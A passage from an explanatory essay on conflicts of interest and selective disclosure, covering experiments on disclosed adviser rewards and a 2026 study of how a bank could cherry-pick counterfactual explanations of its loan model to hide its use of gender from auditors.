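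Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In other experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers earned a reward only if a listener chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended that lottery without mentioning the reward, 52 per cent of listeners agreed. When advisers disclosed the reward, 81 per cent of listeners agreed, although they trusted the advice less. Listeners reported feeling pressed to help the adviser and uncomfortable about refusing. The effect weakened when they learned about the reward from someone else, had time to think, or chose in private. A patient sitting opposite her surgeon may therefore feel much more of this pressure than a person reading an advertisement at home.

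Disclosure works better when listeners can compare the advice with that of a second, unbiased adviser. Even then, it seemed to help only when listeners knew which adviser had a conflict of interest and which didn't, the biased advice was clearly biased, and they received both pieces of advice at once. Other researchers have found benefits when listeners received feedback over many rounds or could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Real advisers often believe what they say, or can plausibly claim to. An expert who picks a flattering but accurate figure can deny deception even more plausibly.

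In a field experiment published in 2021, Susannah Rose, Sah and colleagues tested disclosure on about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Before their appointments, some received a letter disclosing that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. Many took in the information, but the letter did not change how much they trusted their doctors or how often they missed appointments. Perhaps patients didn't know what to do with it, since a patient who knows that a doctor has taken money from a drug company still doesn't know which facts the doctor left out. Similarly, a general warning about hidden draws didn't help the students in Valencia.

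Disclosure may do more good by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that some advisers turned down conflicts when they knew they would have to disclose them, which let them report that they had none.

### When cherry-picking looks like chance

A professional auditor might be able to work out what an interested expert has left out, even if listeners can't. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested how much an auditor could find out about one kind of selective explanation.

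A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for an AI system to reach another decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The bank finds several changes that would have got her the loan, including these:

- She earns €28,000 and is a man.
- She earns €26,000, has a permanent job and is 31.

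Both explanations are true, but only the first reveals that the model uses gender. If the bank's rule is to give the explanation with the fewest changes, it must give her the first one. A bank that wants to hide the role of gender can look at both, then announce that it always gives the explanation with the smallest overall change. With each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first explanation is 1.04 units from her application and the second is 1.02, so the bank would give her the second. The new rule is respectable and researchers often use it, so an auditor who applied it would find nothing wrong.

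Hinns and colleagues then simulated audits using a standard American census dataset. They selected explanations that avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. In the most open setting, the auditor had the model, the code and the stated rule for ranking explanations. When the stated rule was to prefer the smallest overall change, the auditor could see that some explanations were not the best available. When the rule was to prefer the fewest changes, the explanations in the first ten cases all appeared to be the best available, and only a check of 100 cases revealed eight in which a better one existed.

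Detection became harder when the auditor didn't know every detail. Many programs search for explanations at random, and the result depends on a starting number called a seed. The researchers made 100 paired comparisons by running the program with many different seeds, both with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 of them, the explanations that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor looking for unusually poor explanations could have judged the cherry-picked ones better than the honest ones. Changing the seed often made more difference than cherry-picking did. Detection was almost always impractical for an auditor who had only the explanations.

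An auditor who repeats the bank's procedure and gets the same explanation has shown that the procedure could have produced it, but can't tell from this whether the bank also tried other seeds or ranking rules.

Hinns and colleagues prefer rules set in advance to checks made afterwards, because selection can pass for ordinary variation. They propose that regulators and industries agree on the method, the ranking rule and the seeds before anyone sees the results, so that the bank has fewer choices to hide. This is like naming a trial's primary outcome before the first patient joins. Their evidence comes from one dataset and mostly one family of programs, so it doesn't show that selection always goes unnoticed.

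### Poor measures and missing inspectors

A rule made in advance can lock in a bad measure. If a regulator had required every bank to give the explanation with the smallest overall change, the woman would have received the one that hides the role of gender, and the bank would have complied with the rule.

Official fuel figures for European cars became less accurate in a similar way. Manufacturers had to use the same laboratory test, so buyers could compare cars, but they learned to do well on it. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, the gap between official and real fuel consumption grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to about 40 per cent in 2015. The EU began replacing the test in 2017. Buyers who trusted the old figures could still rank cars roughly, but they would have badly underestimated their fuel bills.

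Rules that let researchers change a measure, provided they declare the change, avoid locking in a poor one. But someone must read the declarations and look for undeclared changes. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours per trial, or up to 469 hours for the trials published in five journals over six weeks. When the team sent letters reporting its findings, the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the trial's protocol and registration. Few patients could do that, and few doctors have seven hours to spare for one paper. A single check could serve every reader if the journal printed the result, but two of the five journals printed none of the team's letters.
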